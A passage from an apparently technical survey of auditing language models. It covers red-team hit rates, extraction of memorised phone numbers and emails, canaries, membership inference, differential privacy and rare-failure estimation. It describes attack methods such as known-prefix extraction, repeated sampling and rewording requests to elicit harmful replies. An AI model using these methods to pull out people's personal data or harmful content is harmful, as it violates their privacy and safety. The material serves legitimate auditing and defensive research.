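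Perez and colleagues found an error in their own classifier, which rated the red-team questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training conversations, people trying to provoke a chatbot had always spoken first, so the classifier had learned to treat the first speaker as more offensive. Adding "Hello" as a separate turn before each question removed the effect, because the question no longer came first.

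False alarms could also mean that the true rate of offensive replies is well below the study's main result of 3.7%. The classifier labeled about 84.5% of its own test data correctly. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless replies, nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 flags would be mistakes.

### What the hit rate measures

The Gopher chatbot gave offensive replies to between 3.7% and 42.3% of questions, depending on who or what wrote the questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

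The generator can even change which model looks safer. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a version of GPT-2 as the red-team model and three small chatbots as targets. These are some of the rates of offensive replies they found:

| Source of questions | BlenderBot | Bart | Twitter chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
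| Few-shot | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, after few-shot | 68.9% | 74.5% | 44.9% |

The Twitter chatbot looks the worst of the three in the first row and the best in the last. The last row mostly compares how the chatbots respond to sexual questions, since 83% of the lines the trained model wrote contained the same sexual word. A developer who blocked that word could greatly improve the score without making the chatbot much less abusive.

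Giving every model the same fixed questions removes differences between generators, but the questions go out of date. Huang and colleagues found that newer models made almost no errors on conversation tests from early 2024, while a search adapted to those models still found failures. For a fair comparison, an auditor can run a fresh search against each model with the same generator, judge and number of queries. The auditor should report both the hit rate and the number of different kinds of failure, because a thousand questions about invisibility may reveal only one kind.

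## Testing whether a model gives out its training data

A red-team model finds memorised phone numbers only when one of its questions happens to elicit them. An auditor who has some of the training data can look for them directly by giving the model being audited the text just before a phone number in a training document and checking whether it continues with the right digits. Researchers call it extraction when a model outputs text from its training data. The test needs only black-box access to the model, but its result depends on how many times the auditor tries and whether the model could have guessed the digits.

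### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each next token in the training text. The model can predict much of that text from general patterns, such as grammar or the format of an address. But no general pattern predicts the last digits of Dana Whitlock's phone number, so training can raise their probability only by storing something about that number in the weights.

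The more often a string appears in the training data, the more of it the model stores. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted strings in the fine-tuning data of a small Pythia model and measured how much better it predicted each string than it would have without training on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the improvement was 0.007 for strings that appeared once, 0.035 for two copies, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. Each doubling of the copies increased the improvement three- to fivefold.

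Larger models memorise more. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested four Pythia models on the same 500 documents, and the largest gave out an email address or phone number from three times as many documents as the smallest. Makhlouf and colleagues also found that extraction increased with model size and repetition. A longer prompt makes extraction easier too, because it narrows down which document the model is continuing. With a 16-token prompt, Maricato needed about eight samples to get nearly the full effect of 32, but with a 64-token prompt one sample was enough.

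The kind of text also affects how easily it can be extracted. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and found that repetitive boilerplate, such as form emails, was especially easy to extract. So was unusual text, where the opening words leave few plausible continuations.

Maricato found no sign that deleting duplicate documents before training reduces leaks of personal data, even though repetition is a strong cause of leaks. A Pythia model trained on the full data gave out identifiers from 12.8% of the documents, and one trained on deduplicated data gave them out from 14.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the test was too small to detect a drop of a few percentage points, and the second model went through its smaller data set about one and a half times, which may have cancelled the benefit. Deduplication removes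 only documents that are nearly identical, so one person's email address can still appear in hundreds of different documents.

### Extraction with and without a known prefix

In a known-prefix test, the auditor gives the model the first part of a training document (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the rest. In a test without a known prefix, the auditor uses general prompts or snippets from the web, then checks the replies for text that matches the training data. Perez and colleagues found matches in the Gopher chatbot's replies using the second kind of test.

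The best-known early results also came from tests without a known prefix. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered word-for-word training text from GPT-2 by sampling continuations of text from the internet, as Maricato recounts. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with commercial chatbots. Those results showed that outsiders can extract training data from real products, but the amounts recovered are a minimum because better prompts might have produced more.

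Known-prefix tests usually find more, but they assume that an attacker already has the text before the secret. This is realistic for a standard form or a letter with one line blacked out, but less so for a private email. Other prompts could in principle work better than the original prefix. Liu and colleagues looked for such prompts on GPT-2 and found that an optimised prompt barely outperformed the 50 tokens that came before the passage, though it took hundreds of times as many queries to construct. Giving the model all the preceding text worked best.

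This is good evidence that the original prefix is a sensible default, but it comes from one small model and doesn't cover deliberate concealment. Che and colleagues show that someone who controls the training can make a secret recoverable through an unrelated prompt while the usual tests don't detect it.

### How many copies it takes

Auditors would like to know how often a piece of personal data can appear before a model starts giving it out. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, which they inserted into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times. They fine-tuned four small models, gave each one the text before every address or number, and counted how often greedy decoding produced the right one:

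| Copies | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each row uses different strings, so some rows could contain strings that are easier to extract. To check, the researchers inserted the same 50 strings into Gemma-2-2B's training data at several frequencies. The extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, so the repetition itself caused the increase.

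Drawing ten random samples per string gave much the same results as one greedy completion. For Llama, the ten-sample rates were 0% at one copy, 61% at ten copies and 100% at 50.

How many times a string can appear in the training data before a model is likely to give it out depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose training settings separately for each model to get the best performance on its ordinary tasks. With those settings, Gemma-3 gave out 94% of the strings that appeared ten times, compared with 1% in the table, and VaultGemma gave out 96%, compared with none. Gemma-3 also gave out about 30% of the strings that appeared only once, although this figure varied widely between runs. A developer therefore can't take a safe number of copies from somebody else's experiment.

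The experiment probably makes extraction look easier than it would be with ordinary documents, because the fine-tuning also taught the models to return personal data on request. In the runs in the table, each model trained on the data three times, so it saw even a "single" copy three times.

### Real identifiers in real documents

Maricato tested whether a model would output personal data from its main training data. The test used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. For each document, Maricato gave the model the text before the address or number, drew 32 samples and checked whether any contained that exact address or number.

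Some addresses are so common that a model might produce them after any text. Maricato therefore repeated the test with the preceding text from an unrelated document, and counted a disclosure only if the address or number appeared after the original text but not after the unrelated text. By this standard, Pythia-6.9B disclosed the identifier in 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). It disclosed email addresses more often than phone numbers (21.3% against 9.5%), and disclosed identifiers from documents containing computer code or markup about three times as often as those from prose.

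This control removes common addresses but not good guesses, such as a work email address that a model builds from a person's name and employer. The model couldn't make that guess from the unrelated text, which doesn't mention the person, so the test would count the address as a disclosure. Running the same test on documents that were not in the training data would show how often guessing succeeds. Until someone does that, 16.6% is a sound figure for how often the model produced the right identifier, but it may overstate how often the model had memorised it.

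The figure may also be too low because each document got only 32 attempts. By the 3/m rule, a model that never output a document's identifier in 32 attempts could still output it in up to 9% of completions.

### Counting the attempts

Jamie Hayes and colleagues take this into account by treating extraction as a matter of probability. If *q* is the chance that one sampled completion contains the secret (its elicitation probability), the chance that at least one of *n* completions contains it follows the same formula as for any rare failure:

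1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To find how many samples give a chance *p* of success, solve for *n*:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

With *q* at 0.001, about 693 samples give an even chance of extracting the secret, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance.

An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate *q* from them instead of drawing samples. Suppose a model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit phone number a probability of 50%, and every other digit a lower probability. Then *q* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Greedy decoding would produce this number on the first attempt, because the correct digit is always the most likely one. If even one correct digit were only the second most likely, greedy decoding would miss the number, as it misses the insult in the ladder example. An auditor should therefore use random sampling too.

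Sampling settings can also cause a test to miss memorised text. Liu and colleagues found that the share of passages they could extract from Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at about 1.5%, even when they allowed for 100,000 attempts. They had restricted sampling to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the model could never produce a passage that required a token outside those 40 at any step. An attacker who can change that setting could extract more.

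Liu and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the settings. Access to a model is (l,b)-inextractable, for a given set of protected text, if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ expected queries to obtain any passage of *l* tokens from that set. An event with probability *q* takes 1/q attempts on average, so:

b = −log₂(highest *q* of any protected passage)

If the easiest passage to extract has a *q* of 0.001, then *b* is about 10.

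The estimate of the highest possible *q* assumes an attacker who can choose the best settings for every token. If the right token is the model's third choice, this attacker restricts sampling to the top three tokens and raises the temperature (a setting that evens out the probabilities) until each has a chance of about one in three. A token that ranks *r*-th therefore contributes a factor of 1/*r* to *q*. If eight digits of a phone number rank first and two rank second, *q* is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and *b* is only 2. Under ordinary sampling, if each of the eight digits has a probability of 50% and each of the other two has 40%, the same phone number would take about 1,600 queries on average.

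Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker could do this without already knowing the secret. Some products also don't offer the settings. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 interface gave users neither token probabilities nor control over sampling. The measure is deliberately pessimistic about settings, but it uses only the original preceding text as the prompt, so it would miss a secret that only some other prompt brings out.

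One thoroughly memorised passage is enough to bring *b* down to 0, even if no other passage can be extracted. The share of passages below a chosen *b* is more informative for comparing models. In Liu and colleagues' test on passages from a collection of books, Llama-3.1-8B would output 20% of them within 2³² expected queries, compared with 0.4% for a version trained first to follow instructions and then to avoid copying.

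An attacker who wants anybody's data has an easier task than one who wants Dana's. With *M* protected passages, the protection *b* can drop by as much as log₂ M. If there are a million passages, a *b* of 30 could fall to about 10, or roughly one disclosure in every 1,000 queries.

### Canaries and exposure

To measure memorisation, a developer can plant a secret, called a canary, in the training data. It might read "The account number is", followed by nine random digits. Because the developer made up the number, nobody can find it elsewhere, and extracting it harms no one.

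After training, the developer compares the probability that the model gives to the true number with the probabilities it gives to all the other nine-digit numbers, and ranks them from most to least likely. The exposure score is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 20 bits, and at rank 500 million, halfway down the list, it is 1 bit.

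A model that had learned nothing about the canary would rank it at random, which gives an average exposure of about 1.4 bits. Noor and colleagues compared their strings with 1,000 that were not in the training data, so exposure could not go much above 10 bits. Average exposure was between 2.5 and 9.0 bits for models with ordinary fine-tuning, and between 1.5 and 1.7 bits, which is close to chance, for models fine-tuned with differential privacy.

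A number can have a high exposure score even if the model is unlikely to output it. Suppose the model gives the true number a probability of one in a million and every other number about one in a billion. The true number ranks first and gets the highest possible score, but an attacker would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it.

Canaries also need to be hard to guess, as random digits are. Che and colleagues used a base model to write canaries that read like ordinary text, then checked how many someone could reproduce without access to the trained model. Guessing reproduced 32% of the more predictable canaries and none of the 39 least predictable. A developer who used the predictable ones could easily mistake guesses for memorisation. An unlikely-looking canary isn't necessarily safe, because its safety depends on how predictable the best guess is.

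### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, while extraction tests whether the model outputs it. The simplest membership inference method measures how well the model predicts a text and classifies the text as training data if the prediction is unusually good. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test gives a random training text a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

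Membership in the training data can itself be private. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, showing that a person's record was used reveals that she has the disease.

Membership tests are easy to get wrong because the texts the model trained on and the texts it didn't must be alike in every other way. The widely used WikiMIA benchmark takes the first group from Wikipedia articles about older events and the second from articles about newer ones. Maricato trained a classifier on the words alone, and it separated the groups with an AUC of 0.97 without querying the model under test. A membership test that scored 0.9 on this benchmark might therefore have detected only the articles' dates. On a benchmark that split one collection at random, the word classifier's AUC fell to 0.65, and adding the model's sampled replies did not clearly improve it.

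Auditors can run a similar test on a chatbot that looks things up in a collection of documents. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a method in which the auditor gives the chatbot the first part of a document and compares its reply with the rest. If the document is in the collection, the two should match closely. They found that F1, a common measure of success, was misleading because the test tended to classify documents as being in the collection when the evidence was weak. If 80% of the test documents are in the collection, a test that classifies every document that way gets an F1 of 0.89.

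### Canaries that are already in the data

Testing a finished model with planted canaries would require the developer to train it again. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by using random strings that are already in the training data. Web pages and code contain many such strings, which the researchers call natural identifiers. Examples include shortened web addresses and hashes (strings that software computes from a file to identify it).

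The auditor finds such a string in the training data and generates many more in the same format. Each of these strings was equally likely to have been the one in the data. If the model has learned nothing about the real string, its rank among the generated ones should be random. If real strings keep ranking near the top, the model must have trained on them. This method also solves the problem with WikiMIA, because the generated strings differ from the real ones only in being absent from the training data.

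The evidence from a single string is usually weak. With Pythia-12B, the AUC for telling real strings from generated ones was 0.59 across its training data. Rossi and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from 100 strings at a time to decide whether a model had trained on a whole data set. They were right about all 31 combinations of model and data set in which the model had trained on the data, and all seven in which it hadn't. Seven is a small number for judging false alarms, and the researchers found that carelessly generated strings cause them. If the generated strings use capital letters where the real ones use lowercase, the test can "detect" data that the model wasn't trained on.

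The method needs a list of strings that may have been in the training data, which an outsider may not have. It also measures how well a model reproduces hashes and web addresses, and the results may not hold for phone numbers.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change a trained model. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models:

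P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At an ε of 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at an ε of 5, the limit is 148 times. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions to these limits.

The usual way to train a differentially private model is DP-SGD. At each step, the software calculates how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size (clipping), and adds random noise before updating the model.

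Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with DP-SGD at an ε of 5. The four models gave out none of the inserted strings, either in 9,600 greedy tests or when the researchers drew ten samples for each. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It reduced Llama's extraction rate at ten copies from 64% to 2%, but at 50 copies Llama still gave out every string, and Gemma-3 gave out more than it had without clipping.

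This is strong evidence that the noise helps, although the 9,600 tests reuse the same 800 strings across models and runs. Only 80 strings appeared 50 times, so by the 3/m rule, any one model could still output up to about 4% of such strings.

The protection lowered all three models' accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the score expected from guessing at random among three options. Gemma-2's fell less, from 87% to 74%. With settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2 lost only 8 percentage points, but Llama and VaultGemma lost about as much as before.

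The formal guarantee can't explain why strings with 50 copies stayed hidden. It covers one record, and in the simplest case, without δ, *k* copies of a string multiply ε by *k*. With 50 copies and an ε of 5, the effective ε would be 250, which is practically no guarantee. The models protected these strings far better than the guarantee required. Che and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a Pythia model with up to eight copies of each canary at values of ε from 0.05 to 16. They measured practically no memorisation at any setting, even where the guarantee would have allowed a great deal.

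Differential privacy protects only the data used in the training stage where it is applied. VaultGemma's developers applied it throughout the model's main training. But when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without it, the model gave out 46% of the strings that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

A developer's claim to have used differential privacy also needs checking, since a programming error can break the guarantee without any visible sign. Rossi and colleagues' natural identifiers can be used here too. If an auditor ranks a real string among *c* candidates, including the real one, training that satisfies ε-differential privacy limits the chance that the real one comes first to:

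e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 32 candidates and a claimed ε of 1, the limit is about 8%. About 16 of 197 strings could then rank first without contradicting the claim, compared with six by chance. If 60 did, the claim would be false.

Using more candidates helps to check weaker guarantees. At an ε of 5, the limit is 99% with two candidates, so almost no result could contradict the claim. With 32 candidates, the limit falls to 83%. Rossi and colleagues tested this on Pythia models they had fine-tuned, because they lacked an open model whose main training had used differential privacy. VaultGemma would be an obvious model to test if an auditor could find out which identifiers its training data contained.

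### Whether these measures can replace extraction tests

Liu and colleagues argue that neither differential privacy nor a low score on a membership test is a safe substitute for testing whether a model gives out its training data, because they measure something different. Developers often treat either one as a sign that the model won't give out its data.

Suppose a model would complete a famous quotation correctly 90% of the time without a certain web page in its training data, and 95% of the time with it. That small difference leaves little for a membership test to detect or for differential privacy to prevent, even though the model outputs the quotation nearly every time. Conversely, suppose training raises the probability that a model outputs a phone number from one in a billion to one in a million. A membership test might detect that thousandfold increase, yet the model would hardly ever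 output the number.

Liu and colleagues conclude that limiting one risk does not limit the other. Their proof that differential privacy fails to limit extraction holds for any ε if the model would have produced the text at least a third of the time without training on it. For smaller probabilities, it holds only when ε is small. The proof also compares the largest values that the two risks could take, which is weaker than showing a model where one risk is low and the other is high.

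A chance of one in three is plausible for a famous quotation or a standard legal notice, but not for a stranger's phone number. Che and colleagues take up this point and work out when differential privacy does prevent extraction. If κ (kappa) is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model, then under ε-differential privacy with δ at zero:

chance of extraction ≤ the smaller of e^ε × κ and 1 − (1 − κ)/e^ε

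The result depends greatly on the type of secret. These are the limits for one guess at an ε of 4:

| Secret | Chance of guessing it without the model | Highest chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 180 million |
| Birthday (day and month) | 1 in 365 | 15% |
| Yes-or-no test result | 1 in 2 | 99% |

Differential privacy protects the ten-digit number very well, the birthday somewhat, and the test result hardly at all. If a model with this guarantee gives out a secret more often than the limit for hard-to-guess secrets, that secret must have been easier to guess than it looked. The two papers are therefore compatible, as Che and colleagues say.

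The result depends on conditions that real data often doesn't meet. The chance of guessing must be calculated from everything else the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. If other documents reveal the first six digits of a phone number, only four are left to guess, and the limit rises from one in 180 million to about one in 180. Repeated data also weakens the guarantee. At an ε of 4, ten copies of even a random ten-digit number make the guarantee useless, though the noise may still give some protection in practice.

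Membership tests offer no comparable guarantee, because a low score may only mean that the test was weak. A high score is also a poor predictor of what a model will give out. In Noor and colleagues' second set of runs, one membership test distinguished training strings from other strings with an AUC above 0.96 for three of the four models. But in the main experiment, the same kind of score predicted which training strings the models would give out with an AUC of 0.54. Exposure did better, at 0.69, but would still miss many of the strings at risk.

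Studies disagree partly because they use different membership tests. Liu and colleagues found that scores based directly on how well the model predicts a text are more closely related to extraction than scores that adjust for how predictable the text is in general. The adjustment suits a membership test but removes part of what makes a text easy to extract.

Averages can also hide the risk. Maricato's membership tests found almost no signal across a collection of documents, but Pythia-6.9B output the identifiers in 83 of 500 other documents. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will output addresses or phone numbers should therefore test for that directly and report results for individual documents.

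Membership tests are more useful for secrets that are easy to guess. A model that was not trained on a patient's file will still be right about her yes-or-no test result half the time, so a correct answer is not evidence of memorisation. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a membership test could identify planted text whether or not it was easy to guess. Such a test on the patient's whole file could show that the model was trained on it.

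## Estimating how often a rare output will occur

A search for bad prompts can show that a model can insult people or give out someone's address. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often these failures will occur. In a well-trained model, they are often too rare to count in an ordinary test.

### One prompt or all prompts

"How often" can mean two things. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled completion shows the audit target. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across all the prompts people will send.

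Suppose two models each fail on one message in a million. Model A has an elicitation probability of one in a million for every prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. The public would see about the same number of failures from both, but an auditor would need different methods to find them. Sampling any one prompt several million times would reveal model A's fault but almost certainly miss model B's. Model B is easier to repair once someone has found the bad prompt, because the developer can reproduce the failure.

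### The same request 10,000 times

Real models turn out to have something of model A in them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small chat models 313 openly harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling, and a classifier judged the replies:

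| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to about five of the 313 requests, but with repeated sampling it eventually gave one to about 232. Small samples can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about 1,000 replies per request, and then it looked less safe.

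False alarms inflate "at least one" counts, just as they inflate toxicity probability. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even for a model that never gave a harmful reply. The result for Olmo-3 suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. Even if false alarms caused all of its 17.9%, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would have flagged only about two harmless replies in 100,000. But other models word their refusals differently, so the judge may have made more mistakes on them.

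### Why plain sampling takes so long

The obvious way to measure an elicitation probability *p* is to draw *n* completions and divide the number of failures by *n*. For a rare failure, the typical error of this estimate, as a share of *p*, is:

1 / √(n × p)

If each completion fails with probability *p*, a sample of *n* completions will contain *n* × *p* failures on average. An estimate of *p* typically has a relative error of about 32% when it is based on ten failures, and 10% when it is based on 100. If *p* is 10⁻⁵, a sample of a million completions will contain ten failures on average, while a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

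Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with an error of 10% would take about 100 billion completions, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. That number is for a single prompt, and an auditor may want to test thousands.

An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of one known string directly by multiplying its token probabilities, as with the phone number in the extraction tests. But insults can take too many forms for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities.

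### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws completions from an altered model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(o | x) be the original model's probability of completion *o* after prompt *x*, and q(o | x) the altered model's. Let h(o) be 1 if the completion shows the audit target and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all the failing completions, which can also be written in terms of *q*:

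Σ p(o | x) × h(o) = Σ q(o | x) × [p(o | x) / q(o | x)] × h(o)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's completions. With *k* completions o₁ to oₖ from that model, the estimate is:

(1/k) × Σ [p(oᵢ | x) / q(oᵢ | x)] × h(oᵢ)

Each failure is therefore counted by its weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model writes an insult 5,000 times as often as the original, that insult counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

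Take the prompt about the neighbour who borrowed a ladder, and a better-behaved model that insults him in only one completion out of 10,000. An altered version insults him 20% of the time. The auditor draws 500 completions from the altered version:

| Completion | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Number in 500 | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an idiot" | 0.0024% | 12% | 0.0002 | 60 | 0.012 |
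| "a thief" | 0.0076% | 8% | 0.00095 | 40 | 0.038 |
| Anything harmless | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 | 400 | not counted |

The weighted failures add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 completions gives 0.0001, the correct rate. Plain sampling with 500 completions would have a 95% chance of finding no insults. It would take roughly 750,000 plain samples to get an equally precise estimate.

### How well it works on real models

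Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting each target's internal values as it ran, so that it gave harmful replies more often. A stronger shift produces more failures but takes the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights vary more and the estimate noisier. They used a tenth of the requests to find the setting with the least noise. They could also blend in the original model, so that the altered one could still write anything the original might.

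With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the researchers tested on two of the models with 20 leading questions for each fault.

A saving of 10 to 20 times is useful but far below the 1,500 times in the ladder example. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Over 100 tokens, a ratio of 0.9 at each token would give a weight of 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 would give about 14,000. Small differences between the two models can therefore make the weights vary enormously.

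The method can also go badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose that in every 10,000 completions, the original model threatens the neighbour in one and insults him in another, but the altered model writes threats only once in 100,000. Each threat then has a weight of 10. The true failure rate is 0.0002, but 99.5% of runs with 500 samples contain no threat and give an estimate of about 0.0001. A run with one threat gives an estimate about 100 times too high. Nearly every run is therefore wrong, even though the average over many runs is correct. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and warn that the sampled weights can look steady while the altered model is missing whole types of failure.

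This matters for the smallest figures that Angell and colleagues report. They could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples, which give little information about probabilities below about 10⁻⁴. For one request, they estimate the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹². Confirming that by plain sampling would take about two trillion replies. An auditor can reasonably take such a figure to mean that harmful replies are very rare in the forms the audit looked for, but not as a measured probability.

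### How much the wording matters

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

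Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate such differences, so the researchers checked them with fresh plain samples, drawing 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

Some of the rewordings are milder than the originals. In one request, a customer wants to "trick" a shop by disputing a credit card charge, while the rewording only asks for help to proceed legally, so a more helpful reply to it isn't clearly a failure. But the rise in the fresh samples is large enough that softer wording probably doesn't explain all of it. An auditor who measures one wording very precisely therefore learns little about how the model treats people who ask the same thing in their own words.

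### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted from physics, needs no altered model. It draws every token from the original model but spends more of its effort on texts that seem to be heading for a failure:

1. Start many completions of one prompt, with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. After a few tokens, pause and sort the partial texts into groups that seem about equally likely to end in a failure.
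3. Give every group about the same number of texts by copying some and dropping others at random, and share the group's total weight equally among its texts.
4. Continue all the texts and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are finished.
5. Add up the weights of the completions that show the audit target.

Suppose eight stories start with a weight of 1/8 each, and after a few words seven are cheerful and one is sinister. The method makes four copies of the sinister one, each with a weight of 1/32, and keeps four of the cheerful ones, each with a weight of 7/32. The weights still add up to 1. The model then continues the sinister opening in four ways. If one of these continuations turns toxic, it adds 1/32 to the estimate, whereas a toxic story in a plain sample of eight would add 1/8.

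Copying and dropping never change a group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average however the auditor forms the groups, though good groups make it less noisy.

Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, in which a girl finds an old cabinet, about one story in 80,000 was toxic according to a classifier. Each run used 14,336 samples:

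| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Efficiency (plain sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal values and later by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

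An efficiency of 2.2 means plain sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples for the same precision. Liu and colleagues give an efficiency only for their own method, and the 0.6 for importance sampling comes from applying the same formula to its spread.

Grouping by toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story are rarely toxic. The model's internal values give some early indication of how the story will continue, so the best version groups by those values at first and switches to the toxicity score once there is enough text.

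Even in the best version, the spread between runs is larger than the estimate, so an auditor can learn little more from a single run than the rough size of the probability. A single run is still much more informative than plain sampling with the same budget, which would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs, compared with 2.9% for the best version.

The test can't rank the better methods by accuracy, though Liu and colleagues report how far each method's average is from a reference value. That value comes from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic stories, so its typical error is about 28%. An average within 1% of it is therefore not evidence that a method is more accurate than one whose average is within 10%.

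They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, where their method came closer to the reference values than importance sampling did. But these failures weren't rare enough to need either method. For one hate and harassment request, 3.8% of replies from plain sampling were harmful. The weighted ensemble's average over five runs was 16% too low, while plain sampling with the same number of replies would typically be within about 7%.

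Weighted ensembles have their clearest advantage when the definition of a failure changes. After a set of runs on another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused the old samples. The probability of a failure under the new definition was about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble's estimate was within about 2% of this when grouped by internal values first, while importance sampling's was 58% too low because its altered model was designed for the old definition. People disagree so much about what is toxic that an auditor may well have to change the definition after testing.

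### What other methods estimate

Yang and colleagues also use importance sampling, but they train the altered model to produce the rare output while keeping it close to the original model. Their method, called iterative unalignment, doesn't need examples of the rare output to start with. It only needs a related signal that training can increase, such as the probability of a particular word.

Their tests cover much rarer events than the others, down to one in a billion. Most of the events are simple, such as a given token appearing somewhere in the text, so that the researchers can calculate the true probability from the model's token probabilities. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. But about one in 20 estimates for GPT-2's rarest events was off by a factor of 16 or more.

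One of their case studies, on profanity, is close to toxicity. It estimates how often a text exceeds a threshold on a classifier that adds up a score for each word, and so misses what a word list would miss. The estimation method might suit private data better, since a phone number is a fixed series of tokens, but nobody seems to have tried it for that.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a score is distributed over all the completions of one prompt, including its extreme values. The method cuts a finished completion at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. It then corrects for that preference. The researchers applied it to a model that writes children's stories, scoring how hard the stories were to read, and found texts far less readable than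 any in the training data. Many of them repeated one syllable dozens of times.

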